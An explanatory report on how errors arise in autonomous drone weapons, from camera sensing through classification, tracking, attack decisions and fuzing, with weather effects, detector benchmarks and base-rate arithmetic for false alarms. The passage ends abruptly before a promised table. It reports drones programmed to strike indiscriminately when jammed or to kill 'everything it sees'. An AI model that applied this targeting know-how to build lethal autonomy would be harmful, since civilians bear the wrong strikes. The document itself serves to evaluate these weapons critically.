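# How errors arise in autonomous weapons, from sensor to detonation

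## What an autonomous weapon does between sensing and detonation

An autonomous weapon is one that can find and attack a target after launch without a person choosing that target. The United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition in Directive 3000.09, which describes a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security analysis, points out that from the early 1990s the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, and so arguably met the definition.

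A radar transmitter gives off a fairly distinctive signal, but a tank or a soldier usually does not, so software has to pick it out of a camera image among hedges, wrecks and farm machinery. Cheap cameras and small computers now make this possible on expendable drones, and Russia and Ukraine have both worked hard to develop this capability. Whether such a weapon is safe enough to use depends on how often the software is wrong and what happens when it is.

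Between launch and explosion, the weapon goes through sensing, classification, tracking, attack decision and detonation. Each stage uses the output of the one before, and this onboard sequence is the sensor-to-action chain. Militaries also use the looser term "kill chain", which can include the intelligence work before launch and the damage assessment afterwards. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows that longer sequence, from telephone data to the aftermath of the strike, in a fictional attack that draws on technology already in service.

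### The five stages on one flight

A crew might launch a small drone to search a stretch of road for tanks. Its camera produces perhaps thirty images a second, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. If the image is 1,280 pixels wide and the lens takes in 60 degrees, the picture covers a width of about 1,150 metres at a distance of one kilometre, so a tank seven metres long spans about eight pixels. At 100 metres it spans nearly eighty. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Jack", told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable once a target is only a few pixels in size. His comments appeared in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews in early 2026.

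The classifier, the software that assigns labels, receives the image and produces a list of labels such as "truck" or "tank", each with a position in the picture and a confidence score. An image classifier is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers. To train it, people collect pictures and label what each one shows. Training software then runs each picture through the formula, compares the result with the human label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the two closer. After many repetitions, the formula labels most of the training pictures correctly, and developers test it on pictures that weren't used in training. Nobody writes a definition of a tank, so the formula relies on whatever patterns separated the pictures labeled "tank" from the others, which may include unintended ones such as a muddy background. It also reproduces mistakes in the human labels.

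The system can raise a false alarm by treating something that is not a target as one, as when the classifier labels a tractor "tank", or it can miss a real target. Developers set the minimum score at which the system accepts a label. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, showed Euromaidan Press his company's software putting a percentage above each Russian vehicle, lower for those in the background and as high as 90 for some of the nearer ones. This percentage is a score the software calculates from the image. Somebody has to count correct and incorrect labels to find out whether nine in ten labels with a score of 90 are right. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human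 pilots could spot.

Next, the tracker receives labels and positions from successive images and works out which belong to the same object. If an object labelled "tank" appears slightly further left in each image, the tracker links the sightings, estimates the object's speed and predicts where it will be a moment later. It passes on a track, which is a running record of where one object is and how it is moving. Simpler systems do without most of the classifier. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a survey of Russian and Ukrainian efforts, describes drones that, once a person has identified a target, store an image of it and lock onto it even as it moves.

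At the attack decision step, the weapon checks the track, the label and the score against limits that people set before launch. These limits define which kinds of object it may attack, where, how late and above what score. The weapon then issues a command to attack, keep searching or break off. In many designs, this step only compares a few numbers with a few thresholds.

The last stage is the fuze, the device that keeps the warhead safe, arms it and detonates it. It receives a command to arm and then a trigger, such as contact with a surface. Its output is an explosion, so no later stage can correct an error.

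By the time the warhead arms, the system has reduced a scene with a road, a ditch and a vehicle to a label, a score and a moving point. If the label is wrong, a tracker that works correctly will still follow the wrong object, and the system will decide whether to attack by checking that label against its target list. There is one natural chance to correct the error, because the object fills more pixels as the drone approaches, but this helps only if the designers let a new classification cancel an attack that has already begun.

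Real systems don't always separate the stages as clearly as the imagined one. Euromaidan Press reports that some developers use one model to process the video, another to identify possible targets and a third to work out the steering. Others give an AI agent the task without specifying the method, which makes the boundaries between stages harder to find and test. A weapon also depends on more than its image software. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching terrain, called the neural network "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well".

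### Faults, errors, failures and how a flight can end

A fault is a broken part, such as a cracked lens, a loose connector or a dead memory chip. An error is a wrong result inside the system, such as the label "tank" on a tractor or a track that has jumped from one vehicle to another. A failure is a harmful or useless outcome in the world.

Faults, errors and failures do not always occur together. If the software labels a tractor "tank" but the tractor is outside the permitted area, the weapon rejects it at the attack decision. An evaluator who counts only failures will miss that error, though the same error could lead to an attack on a tractor inside the area. Errors can also arise without a fault. For example, the classifier may mislabel a tractor because its training pictures contained none of that type. An engineer who inspects the drone afterwards will find every component working.

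A flight can end in five ways. The drone may hit its intended target, though blast and fragments can still reach people nearby. The target may escape because the software never recognised it or lost it on the way. The drone may attack the wrong object. It may detonate at the wrong time or place, for example short of the tank or above its own launch crew. Or the warhead may fail to detonate, leaving a dud whose live explosive endangers anyone who finds it.

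Real failures can be hard to classify. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet-3 drone locking onto an armoured vehicle, swerving at the last minute and striking a pile of debris. The drone both missed its target and hit the wrong object. The footage cannot establish whether the error lay in the tracking or the steering.

Russian drones with automatic target detection respond to Ukrainian jamming over Kyiv in different ways depending on their program, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on military technology, told the Financial Times. He said the standard program keeps the drone searching for as long as it has fuel, while another makes it strike anywhere, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the newspaper's report. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian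 drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, also reports him saying that such drones now strike wherever they happen to be. If he is right, a drone running the second program can cause harm while working as its programmers intended. An evaluator therefore has to define failure before looking at any results, and cannot take that definition from the software.

A single success rate does not distinguish between failing to find a target and attacking the wrong object. Suppose two drones each hit the intended target on 80 flights out of 100. On the other 20 flights, the first fails to find its target 19 times and attacks a wrong object once, while the second fails to find its target 5 times and attacks a wrong object 15 times. Both have a success rate of 80 per cent, but the second is much more dangerous to launch over a road with civilian traffic. A wrong attack may kill civilians or people on the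 crew's own side, whereas a crew whose drone fails to find its target loses the drone and some time, and can usually send another.

Sending more weapons can compensate for misses, but it also increases the number of wrong attacks. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), an investigation from November 2026, says that even if the algorithms are wrong 25 per cent of the time, the quantity of cheap weapons cancels the drawback. For misses this is correct, at least in theory. If each drone has a one-in-four chance of missing the target and the chances are independent, the chance that three drones all miss is 1 in 64. But if the 25 per cent are wrong attacks, a hundred drones produce about 25 of them, and two hundred produce about 50. Even for misses, the calculation fails when a common cause such as fog blinds all the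 drones together, because the chances are then no longer independent.

Misses can also cause harm. A tank that survives may shell a village, and a defensive drone that fails to recognise an incoming missile lets it through. How heavily to weigh misses against mistaken strikes depends on the mission, and reasonable commanders will differ. Separate counts of the two errors let commanders make that judgment themselves. A single percentage is a poor measure because it gives a lost drone and a dead bystander the same weight.

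### Who chooses the target

Under remote control, a person watches the drone's video, recognises the target, decides to attack and steers the drone until it strikes. Under terminal guidance, the person still chooses the target, but the drone steers itself over the last part of the flight, so jamming near the target no longer protects it. According to Just Security, for example, operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 for most of the mission and gave up control only for the final dive. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target after launch, and every stage of the chain runs without human help.

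The Pentagon uses slightly different categories. Its semi-autonomous class covers weapons that attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and it includes terminal guidance. Operator-supervised weapons fall between this class and the autonomous one. They can select and attack targets by themselves while a person watches and can intervene. Other writers speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The line between classes can be unclear. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, it is doubtful that a person still chose those targets, and the Pentagon's directive does not settle the question.

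A weapon may also be capable of more autonomy than its operators use. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call on each attack. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, a credit-card-sized computer like the Raspberry Pi 4 is enough for navigation by camera, and boards of similar power can keep a drone on a target that a person chose. Detecting and classifying targets takes a more expensive but freely available module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin. They argue that a drone with such a module needs no new technology to operate without the person. An evaluator who has tested such a drone only with an operator approving each attack therefore hasn't tested how it performs without that approval.

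The level of autonomy also determines where errors can enter. With terminal guidance, the person is responsible for identifying the target and deciding to attack, and the machine's own errors are mostly in tracking, steering and fuzing. This division holds only while the person actually checks the target. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN cite research by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute on systems in which software proposes targets and a person approves them. Operators may trust the proposal more than their own assessment, and the faster proposals arrive, the less time they have to check each one, so a hurried approval adds little protection against a false alarm.

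### What is in use in late 2026

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), went further and said that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield at all. AI helped with particular functions, such as recognising targets and steering drones on their final approach, and people decided on attacks. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

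Even then there were exceptions. The Institute for the Study of War itself described a Russian drone that reportedly detected, classified and selected targets with no operator approving the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day, in test groups of two to six. Just Security names the Russian V2U, in use since February 2025, as a reported case of full autonomy. Early in 2026 Euromaidan Press still concluded that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, although one of the developers it interviewed said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. These statements are easier to reconcile if Euromaidan Press meant that nobody had made such weapons reliable in large numbers.

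By December 2026 remote control was still very common. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, which gives an enemy no radio signal to jam, had risen from about a fifth to 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, described Russian long-range attack drones that carry cameras and relay radio signals to one another, so that a distant pilot can steer them into buildings in Kyiv. Both sides also regularly use terminal guidance.

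Full autonomy has moved from trials to reported use, chiefly on the Russian side. Kryzhanivska (2026), in the 5 December *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported in August that Ukrainian investigators had found object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. The drones that Beskrestnov described are also fully autonomous for at least part of their flight if they lose their link, keep searching and attack what they find.

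None of these accounts gives a count of fully autonomous attacks. Ukraine alone set aside money for 9 million drones in 2026 (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 14 November). Judging by what soldiers and developers say, fully autonomous attacks are probably a small share of the total. Onlookers can rarely tell from an explosion whether a person or a machine chose the target.

### The test near Bakhmut

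Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist in an interview published in June 2026 that about two years earlier a Ukrainian unit had sent fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers and killed some of them. According to Шподарева (2026), *Без оператора і без зв’язку* ("Without an operator and without a link"), which retells the interview, the unit launched ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew three to five kilometres to a set part of the front, where they began searching for targets and attacking them. They sent back no video and had no other link to their crew. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

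Many outlets carried the story, but they all repeat the account of one man, who was not present at the test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) adds "if true", and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents it as the manufacturer's claim. Nothing in the account is implausible, but it leaves out almost everything an evaluator would want to know.

If each reported victim was hit by one drone, seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have found nothing, crashed, failed to explode or attacked something that nobody went to look for. Nobody has published a count of the people and vehicles in the area before the attack, so the number of targets the software missed is unknown. After an inspection found dead soldiers, the unit concluded that the drones had killed them, but other weapons were also killing people on that front, and the published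 accounts do not explain how the unit ruled those out. Without video from the drones, nobody could compare what the classifier reported with what was there. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) notes that it is also unclear how well the drones chose and attacked targets compared with human pilots.

Kokhanovskyy said of the drones that "everything it sees will be killed". Under such a rule, a drone tells targets from other things almost entirely by whether they are inside the search area, so a farmer or a Ukrainian patrol there would have counted as a correct detection. The test could not have recorded such an attack as a false alarm unless somebody had first written down, independently of the software, who was a legitimate target.

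Kokhanovskyy said that the system never went into wider use, and AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that his company has not repeated the trial. One academic told New Scientist that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping people involved. That may be so, but Ukraine's prohibition on fully autonomous targeting of people at the final stage would explain the lack of a second test just as well as poor results would.

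## Checking the sensor: weather, darkness and camera faults

The drones in the reported test near Bakhmut sent back no video, so nobody can check whether their cameras gave the software a usable picture. No later stage can recover detail the sensor never recorded. Weather and darkness remove detail even when the camera works properly. Camera faults can do the same on a clear day, and a few produce a sharp, ordinary-looking picture that is wrong.

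### How fog, rain, snow and darkness change a picture

Fog is a cloud of microscopic water droplets, which scatter light, reduce contrast and blur the image, as Rothmeier and Huber explain in *Performance Evaluation of Object Detection Algorithms Under Adverse Weather Conditions*. Some of the light from a tank scatters away before it reaches the lens. Daylight from all around scatters into the same line of sight, so the tank fades towards the grey of the fog. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, give the formula that most researchers use to simulate this:

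recorded brightness = true brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t)

Here t is the fraction of the object's own light that arrives, and it falls exponentially with distance. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which a dark object keeps only 2 per cent of its contrast against the horizon. Since exp(−3.912) is 0.02, the share of contrast left at any range is

exp(−3.912 × range / visibility)

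At 500 metres, about 82 per cent of the contrast remains when visibility is 10 kilometres, and about 14 per cent when it is 1 kilometre. If a tank is 50 steps darker than the road on a camera's 256-step brightness scale, the difference shrinks to 41 steps in the clearer air, which hardly matters. In the fog it shrinks to 7, and the random noise of a cheap camera may be nearly as large. If the drone flies to within 100 metres of the tank in the fog, 68 per cent of the contrast remains.

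The formula assumes uniform fog and a horizontal line of sight. Real fog is patchy, and a drone camera pointed steeply down through a thin layer may get a much clearer picture than one pointed along it. A weather station's visibility reading is therefore only a rough guide to what the camera recorded.

Distance also reduces the number of pixels on a target. The camera described earlier, 1,280 pixels wide with a 60-degree lens, covers a width of about 577 metres at a range of 500 metres. That gives 2.2 pixels per metre, or about 10 pixels for a car 4.5 metres long. A 30-degree lens would put more than 20 pixels on the same car, but it would search a much narrower strip and would not reduce the effect of the fog. An evaluator needs to know both the pixel count and the contrast, because ten pixels at 14 per cent contrast give a classifier much less information than ten clear ones.

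Rain also dims the scene, and it adds streaks close to the lens and reflections on wet roads. Dust and smoke weaken contrast much as fog does, but in patches. In war, moving vehicles and explosions often raise them right where the sensor is pointed. Falling snow hides the target, while lying snow changes the background and can cover the target. Waymo's *Creating an all weather driver* (2025), a company account of self-driving cars, describes snow ranging from a light dusting to a complete whiteout, so a test report that lists only "snow" leaves the severity unclear.

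Images taken in darkness are noisy because light arrives at a pixel as separate particles, called photons, and their number varies at random by roughly its square root. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons varies by about 1 per cent, while one that collects 100 varies by about 10 per cent. The camera can gather more light by keeping the shutter open longer, but then any movement blurs the picture. Glare from the sun, a searchlight or a reflection overwhelms part of the sensor with too much light and spreads a haze of stray light over the rest.

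### Camera faults, including those that leave a normal picture

Unlike rain in the air, a raindrop on the lens stays in the same place in the picture as the drone turns, smearing whatever passes behind it. A crack or scratch also stays in place, but it can be harmless until the light changes. *WRRT-DETR* (2025), a study of drone images at sea, notes that scratches and oil smudges on a lens often cause bright streaks in flare. A camera that passed inspection at noon may therefore give a poor picture when the drone flies towards a low sun.

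Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a field test in western Ukraine in which a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a D4, a cheap attack drone that uses its own camera and onboard software to find the object in the pictures. Light rain began shortly after the D4 took off, blurring its camera and sending it off course for about 20 minutes. The D4 then corrected itself without any input from the operators and reached the car.

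The recovery is encouraging, but this was one flight, and the report does not include how far the drone strayed or whether its software detected that the picture was bad. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 33 kilometres in 20 minutes, and an evaluator would want to know what an armed drone might have attacked in that time.

Overexposure happens when a pixel reaches its maximum value. If two surfaces both read 255 on the 256-step scale, no later processing can separate them. Automatic exposure reduces the problem but sets one level for the whole scene, so a dark vehicle on bright snow may come out as a featureless silhouette. Motion blur is easy to estimate. The example camera has about 21 pixels per degree. If the drone turns at 30 degrees a second, the scene moves across the image at 640 pixels a second, and a shutter open for a hundredth of a second blurs every point over more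 than six pixels, which is most of the length of the ten-pixel car.

Dead pixels always give the same reading. A few of them hardly matter when a tank spans eighty pixels, but when a target is only a few pixels across, one dead pixel changes a noticeable part of its image.

Software on the weapon can catch many of these faults by counting the pixels at maximum brightness, measuring how sharp the edges are, and checking for a patch that stays fixed while the rest of the scene moves. A lost signal or a black image is even easier to detect. These checks take little computing power, but each needs a threshold, and a sharpness check may report a dirty lens when the camera is viewing a smooth snowfield.

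A frozen frame is harder to catch because the picture looks normal. The camera or its software keeps delivering the last image, and the classifier returns the same label and confidence score every time. If the software treats repeated sightings as confirmation, it will count thirty copies of one picture as thirty separate observations that agree. A live camera almost never produces two identical images, because its noise changes, so an exact repeat suggests a frozen frame. A stronger check compares the images with readings from the drone's motion sensors. If the sensors register a turn but the scene stays still, the camera feed is frozen.

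A camera knocked slightly out of line can also cause errors in location. If it is off by one degree, an object 500 metres away appears almost nine metres to the side of its true position. The software may then place a car inside the permitted area when it is outside, even if the picture is sharp and the label is right. Inspecting the image alone would not reveal this. Somebody has to point the camera at an object in a known position and compare that position with the one the system calculates.

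### The Maven figures for snow

Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in satellite and other imagery, correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, falling to 30 per cent in snow, while soldiers were correct 84 per cent of the time, according to Bloomberg figures cited in York's Kyiv Independent article *NYT* (2024). OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a disused tank in satellite pictures and prompted soldiers to confirm it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

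These figures include no result for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from pictures that were hard for anyone. They also don't include a count of false alarms.

The cause may have been unfamiliar ground more than poor visibility. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, says that Maven's training pictures came disproportionately from deserts. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. That result was as low as the one in snow. The distinction matters because developers can add pictures of snowy fields to the training set, but more training cannot help a model find a tank that the camera did not record.

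*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had worked on Maven with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers there noticed that the software got worse when the weather changed, and helped the developers improve it across different conditions. Probasco gives no percentages for its performance before or after this work. Maven has since spread to all of the US military's commands, according to The Wire China, so the 30 per cent figure is best read as a record of the software around early 2024 and is a poor guide to its present performance.

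### Detection experiments in fog, rain and haze

Newer experiments are better documented, though most concern cars or small drones. Researchers usually summarise results as mean average precision, a score that falls when the software misses objects, marks their positions inaccurately or raises false alarms. The score runs from 0 to 100, but a score of 50 does not mean that the software found half the objects, and scores from different sets of images are not comparable.

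In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of simulated fog to videos of drones filmed from the ground. Their detector, trained only on clear images, scored 56.7 in clear air, 37.3 in the lightest fog and 2.2 in the thickest. The share of drones it found fell from 92 per cent to 38 per cent by the third level. More than nine-tenths of the total loss had occurred by the sixth level.

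A trial on one clear day and one day of thick fog would not have shown the fog level at which the scores collapsed. The exact shape of the curve depends on the simulation, which put the thickest fog in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were. With the fog spread evenly, the scores ranged from 49.2 to 11.4. The ten fog levels also do not correspond to visibility in metres, so a commander cannot match a weather forecast to these results.

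Levy Birkental and colleagues cite earlier work by Munir and others on the same type of detector. In that work, a more lenient version of the score fell from 95.6 to 47.9 in torrential rain and to 21.9 under heavy motion blur, so a shaking or fast-turning camera can impair detection more than heavy rain does.

Whether fog causes misses or false alarms may depend on the background. When Pouladi and colleagues tested detectors on small drones in the sky, fog mainly caused misses. An empty sky contains little that resembles a target. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that pictures taken from drones looking down often have more complex backgrounds, with irregularly scattered objects of widely varying size. A foggy street has many half-visible shapes that software could mistake for a vehicle, so results from the sky may understate the danger of fog for a weapon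 that searches the ground.

Images of real weather are harder to collect. For *Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025), van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues filmed people, vehicles and animals in wind, rain and haze from fixed cameras 30 metres up. The average object measured between 12 and 19 pixels, close to the car in the worked example. They compared a detector that used one image at a time with a version that used three images taken a second apart. In haze, the single-image detector scored 59 and the three-image version scored 81. Movement evidently helps a detector find objects that are too faint to recognise in a single image.

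A weapon would gain less from this than the scores suggest. The cameras were stationary, whereas everything in a drone's picture moves, so its software would first have to correct for the drone's own motion. Van Lier and colleagues also counted every object as one class, so their detector had to find objects but didn't have to distinguish a cyclist from a truck.

### Cleaning the picture or training for bad weather

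Developers have two main remedies. They can run restoration software that tries to remove the haze before the classifier receives the image, or they can train the classifier on bad-weather pictures, usually made by adding simulated fog, rain or snow to clear ones.

*Delving into Cascaded Instability* (2025) reports that image restoration helped one detector much less on real haze than on simulated haze. It raised the detector's score from 50.5 to between 78 and 80 on simulated images, but only from 42.6 to about 46 on real ones. Restoration software is usually trained on simulated haze, and it seems to become good at removing that kind of haze in particular.

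*HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in images taken from drones. The team took 600 pictures of cars, trucks and buses in real fog and made thousands of simulated ones. A detector trained on clear images scored 21.5 on the real fog. Nine restoration methods changed that score by between −1.9 and +2.7 points. The same type of detector scored 33.4 after training on simulated haze and then on some of the real pictures.

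Feng and colleagues report scores for a second detector with and without this two-step training. On simulated haze it scored 49.5 both times. On real haze it scored 25.6 without the two steps and 35.6 with them. Someone who had tested only on simulated haze would have seen no difference. Scores also varied widely by vehicle type. The detector that reached 33.4 overall scored 54.2 for cars and 12.5 for trucks. The truck score is rough because the real test set contained only 142 trucks, but a military buyer would care more about trucks than cars.

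Restoration can also make tracking worse. In one of the test videos used by Pouladi and colleagues, a detector trained on clear images lost its target for much of the time in medium fog, and restoration raised its tracking score from 0.27 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. But in the heaviest fog, restoration lowered the score of another detector, already trained on foggy images, from 0.58 to 0.11, presumably because the restored images no longer resembled anything in that detector's training. An assessor therefore has to test the exact combination of restoration and classifier that the weapon will use in flight.

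Training on simulated weather has worked better. For *Beyond Clear Skies*, Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2026) made 55,187 artificial images of drones over cities in various seasons, with rain, snow and fog. Detectors trained on them missed fewer drones and raised fewer false alarms in real footage, and did best when the weather images supplemented other training data. In van Lier and colleagues' tests, training on simulated haze improved the single-image detector overall but did not help with objects smaller than ten pixels, which retained too little information to learn from.

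Training on foggy images also makes detection worse in clear weather. When Levy Birkental and colleagues trained their detector on an equal mix of clear and foggy images, its score at the fifth fog level rose from 8.8 to 40.8, but its score in clear air fell by 9 per cent. The share of its clear-air detections that were false rose from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. This trade-off suits an airport that wants warning of drones in fog. For a weapon, nearly doubling the proportion of false detections in clear weather could outweigh the gain in fog, so the choice should depend on how often the weapon will fly in each kind of weather.

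### When a second sensor helps

Other sensors record different things and so fail in different weather. The table gives the usual pattern for sensors small enough for a drone.

| Sensor | What it records | Where it does well | Where it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-light camera | Reflected light | Fine detail in clear daylight | Fog, dust, darkness, glare |
| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Darkness, some smoke and thin haze | Thick fog, heavy rain, targets as warm as their surroundings |
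| Radar | Echoes of radio waves | Darkness, fog, dust, most snow | Fine detail; clutter from the ground and heavy rain |
| Lidar | Echoes of laser pulses | Distance and shape, day or night | Fog, rain, snow and spray |

A thermal camera is the most common addition. It helps at night, but less in fog than people often expect. During the 36-hour closure of London's Gatwick Airport after drone sightings, dense fog and light rain or drizzle reportedly hampered both visual and thermal cameras, according to Levy Birkental and colleagues. Thermal images also lose contrast when the target and the ground reach the same temperature, as often happens around dawn and dusk. Affordable thermal cameras tend to have fewer pixels. One with 640 pixels across the same 60 degrees would put five on the car at 500 metres. Evidence on thermal cameras in bad weather is thin because most collections of thermal images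 concentrate on good conditions, as *Descriptor LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset LYNRED MDS* (2026) points out.

Lidar works in the dark, but in fog its light has to cross the droplets twice. If 14 per cent of the light gets through on the way out, about 2 per cent of the original light remains after the return trip. Droplets and snowflakes also send back echoes, which can look like objects. CCAM's *ROADVIEW Advances Automated Driving in Rain, Fog and Snow* reports that filtering out these echoes improved object detection by at most 2 per cent. A study cited in *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) found that road spray caused both missed objects and "ghost objects" in lidar and camera detectors.

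Bad weather degrades radar less than other sensors. *All-Weather Object Recognition Using Radar and Infrared Sensing* (2020), a thesis on self-driving cars, uses radar for that reason, after showing that a standard camera detector failed on most of a set of foggy road scenes. However, a small radar produces a coarse image, which can show that a large metal object is on the road but may not distinguish a tank from a bus.

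A weapon with two sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each sensor finds 90 per cent of targets and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of other objects, and their errors are independent. If the weapon attacks only when both agree, it finds 81 per cent of targets and accepts 0.25 per cent of other objects. If either is enough, it finds 99 per cent and accepts nearly 10 per cent. If fog then cuts the visible camera's share to 40 per cent, a weapon that needs both to agree finds only 36 per cent of targets. Letting it ignore the camera in fog, as developers will be tempted to do, removes the protection against false alarms and leaves the weapon relying on one sensor in the weather where a mistake is hardest to notice. The assumption of independent errors is also optimistic, since thick fog can degrade both sensors together.

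A disagreement between cameras can be useful. If the visible camera shows a tank and the thermal camera shows an object as cold as the field around it, the tank may be a wreck or a decoy. But if the thermal camera shows a warm vehicle and the visible image is only grey, the visible image provides no evidence either way. To treat these cases differently, the software needs a measure of each image's current quality.

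### What an assessor should ask to see

The developer should supply separate results for each condition, with misses and false alarms counted separately and the range stated. It should also give the visibility in metres for fog, the rate in millimetres per hour for rain, and whether snow was falling, lying or both. *DSERT RoLL* (2026), a dataset for testing several sensors together, shows that this breakdown is practical. It separates clear weather, fog, light and heavy rain, and light and heavy snow, at distances up to 70 metres. A weapon that starts searching at 500 metres needs the same breakdown over a longer range.

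The results should also show which pictures were real, which were simulated, and which conditions the developers left out. *WRRT-DETR*'s 20,000 artificial sea images cover fog, glare and low light but exclude rain and snow, because inspection drones generally don't fly in heavy rain or snow. That reasoning is sound for inspection work but not for an army that intends to launch in the rain.

Even if a weapon scores well in each condition, the assessor still needs to know what it does when its picture is worse than in the tests. It might keep searching, fly on towards the last known position, switch to another sensor, or break off and return. The assessor should see the threshold and time limit for each response, then watch how an unarmed drone responds to a wet lens, a frozen image and a camera pointed at the sun. Some responses are dangerous by design, like the Russian program that reportedly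 makes a jammed drone strike wherever it happens to be. Others are safe only with limits. For example, a drone that wanders for 20 minutes until its lens clears needs a boundary it cannot cross while its picture is poor, and a block on attacking until the picture has recovered.

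## Checking the classifier: wrong labels, false confidence and rare targets

Even with a clean lens and clear air, the classifier may label a tractor as a tank with a high confidence score. Because military vehicles are rare on most roads, it may also classify most vehicles correctly and still raise more false alarms than correct alarms. An evaluator has to measure both problems and check whether an image contains the information the label is supposed to convey.

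### How a detector finds, labels and scores objects

Strictly, a classifier labels a picture of one object. A weapon has to find the objects first, and software that both finds and labels them is called a detector. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) compares two families of detector that are fast enough for live video. One is YOLO, short for "You Only Look Once", which passes the whole image through a single network that predicts boxes and label scores together. A typical version produces thousands of candidate boxes, nearly all with scores close to zero, and discards those below a minimum score. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same vehicle, so most versions keep the highest-scoring box and delete any that overlap it heavily. If two trucks are parked side by side, this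 step can delete the box around one of them, and the drone then records only one truck.

The other family, DETR, predicts a set of objects directly and doesn't need to delete duplicates. An older design, the two-stage detector, first proposes regions that may contain an object of any kind and then labels each region separately.

Evaluators score a detector's box by dividing the area it shares with a hand-drawn box by the total area the two cover. A lenient test counts the box as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5, while a strict test averages the detector's results over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Liezenga and colleagues found that some detectors scored lower because their boxes left out the tank's barrel. If the hand-drawn box is 90 pixels long with the barrel and the detector's box covers only the 70-pixel hull, the ratio is 0.78, which passes the lenient test but fails the strict test's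 higher thresholds. The drone has still found the tank, so a strict score can make a detector look worse at finding tanks than it is.

A fixed formula converts the network's raw output to a confidence score between 0 and 1. Training raises the score for right labels and lowers it for wrong ones on the training pictures, but there is no guarantee that the scores will behave the same way on other pictures.

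### Choosing a threshold when targets are rare

Suppose a drone passes over a road that carries 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. Its classifier finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980. It raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27 per cent of its alarms are correct.

A better classifier that still finds 90 per cent of targets but wrongly flags only 1 per cent of non-targets gives about 10 false alarms, so about 65 per cent of its alarms are right. Raising the first classifier's minimum score won't usually achieve this, because a higher minimum also discards real targets. The table uses invented figures for one classifier at four settings on the same road.

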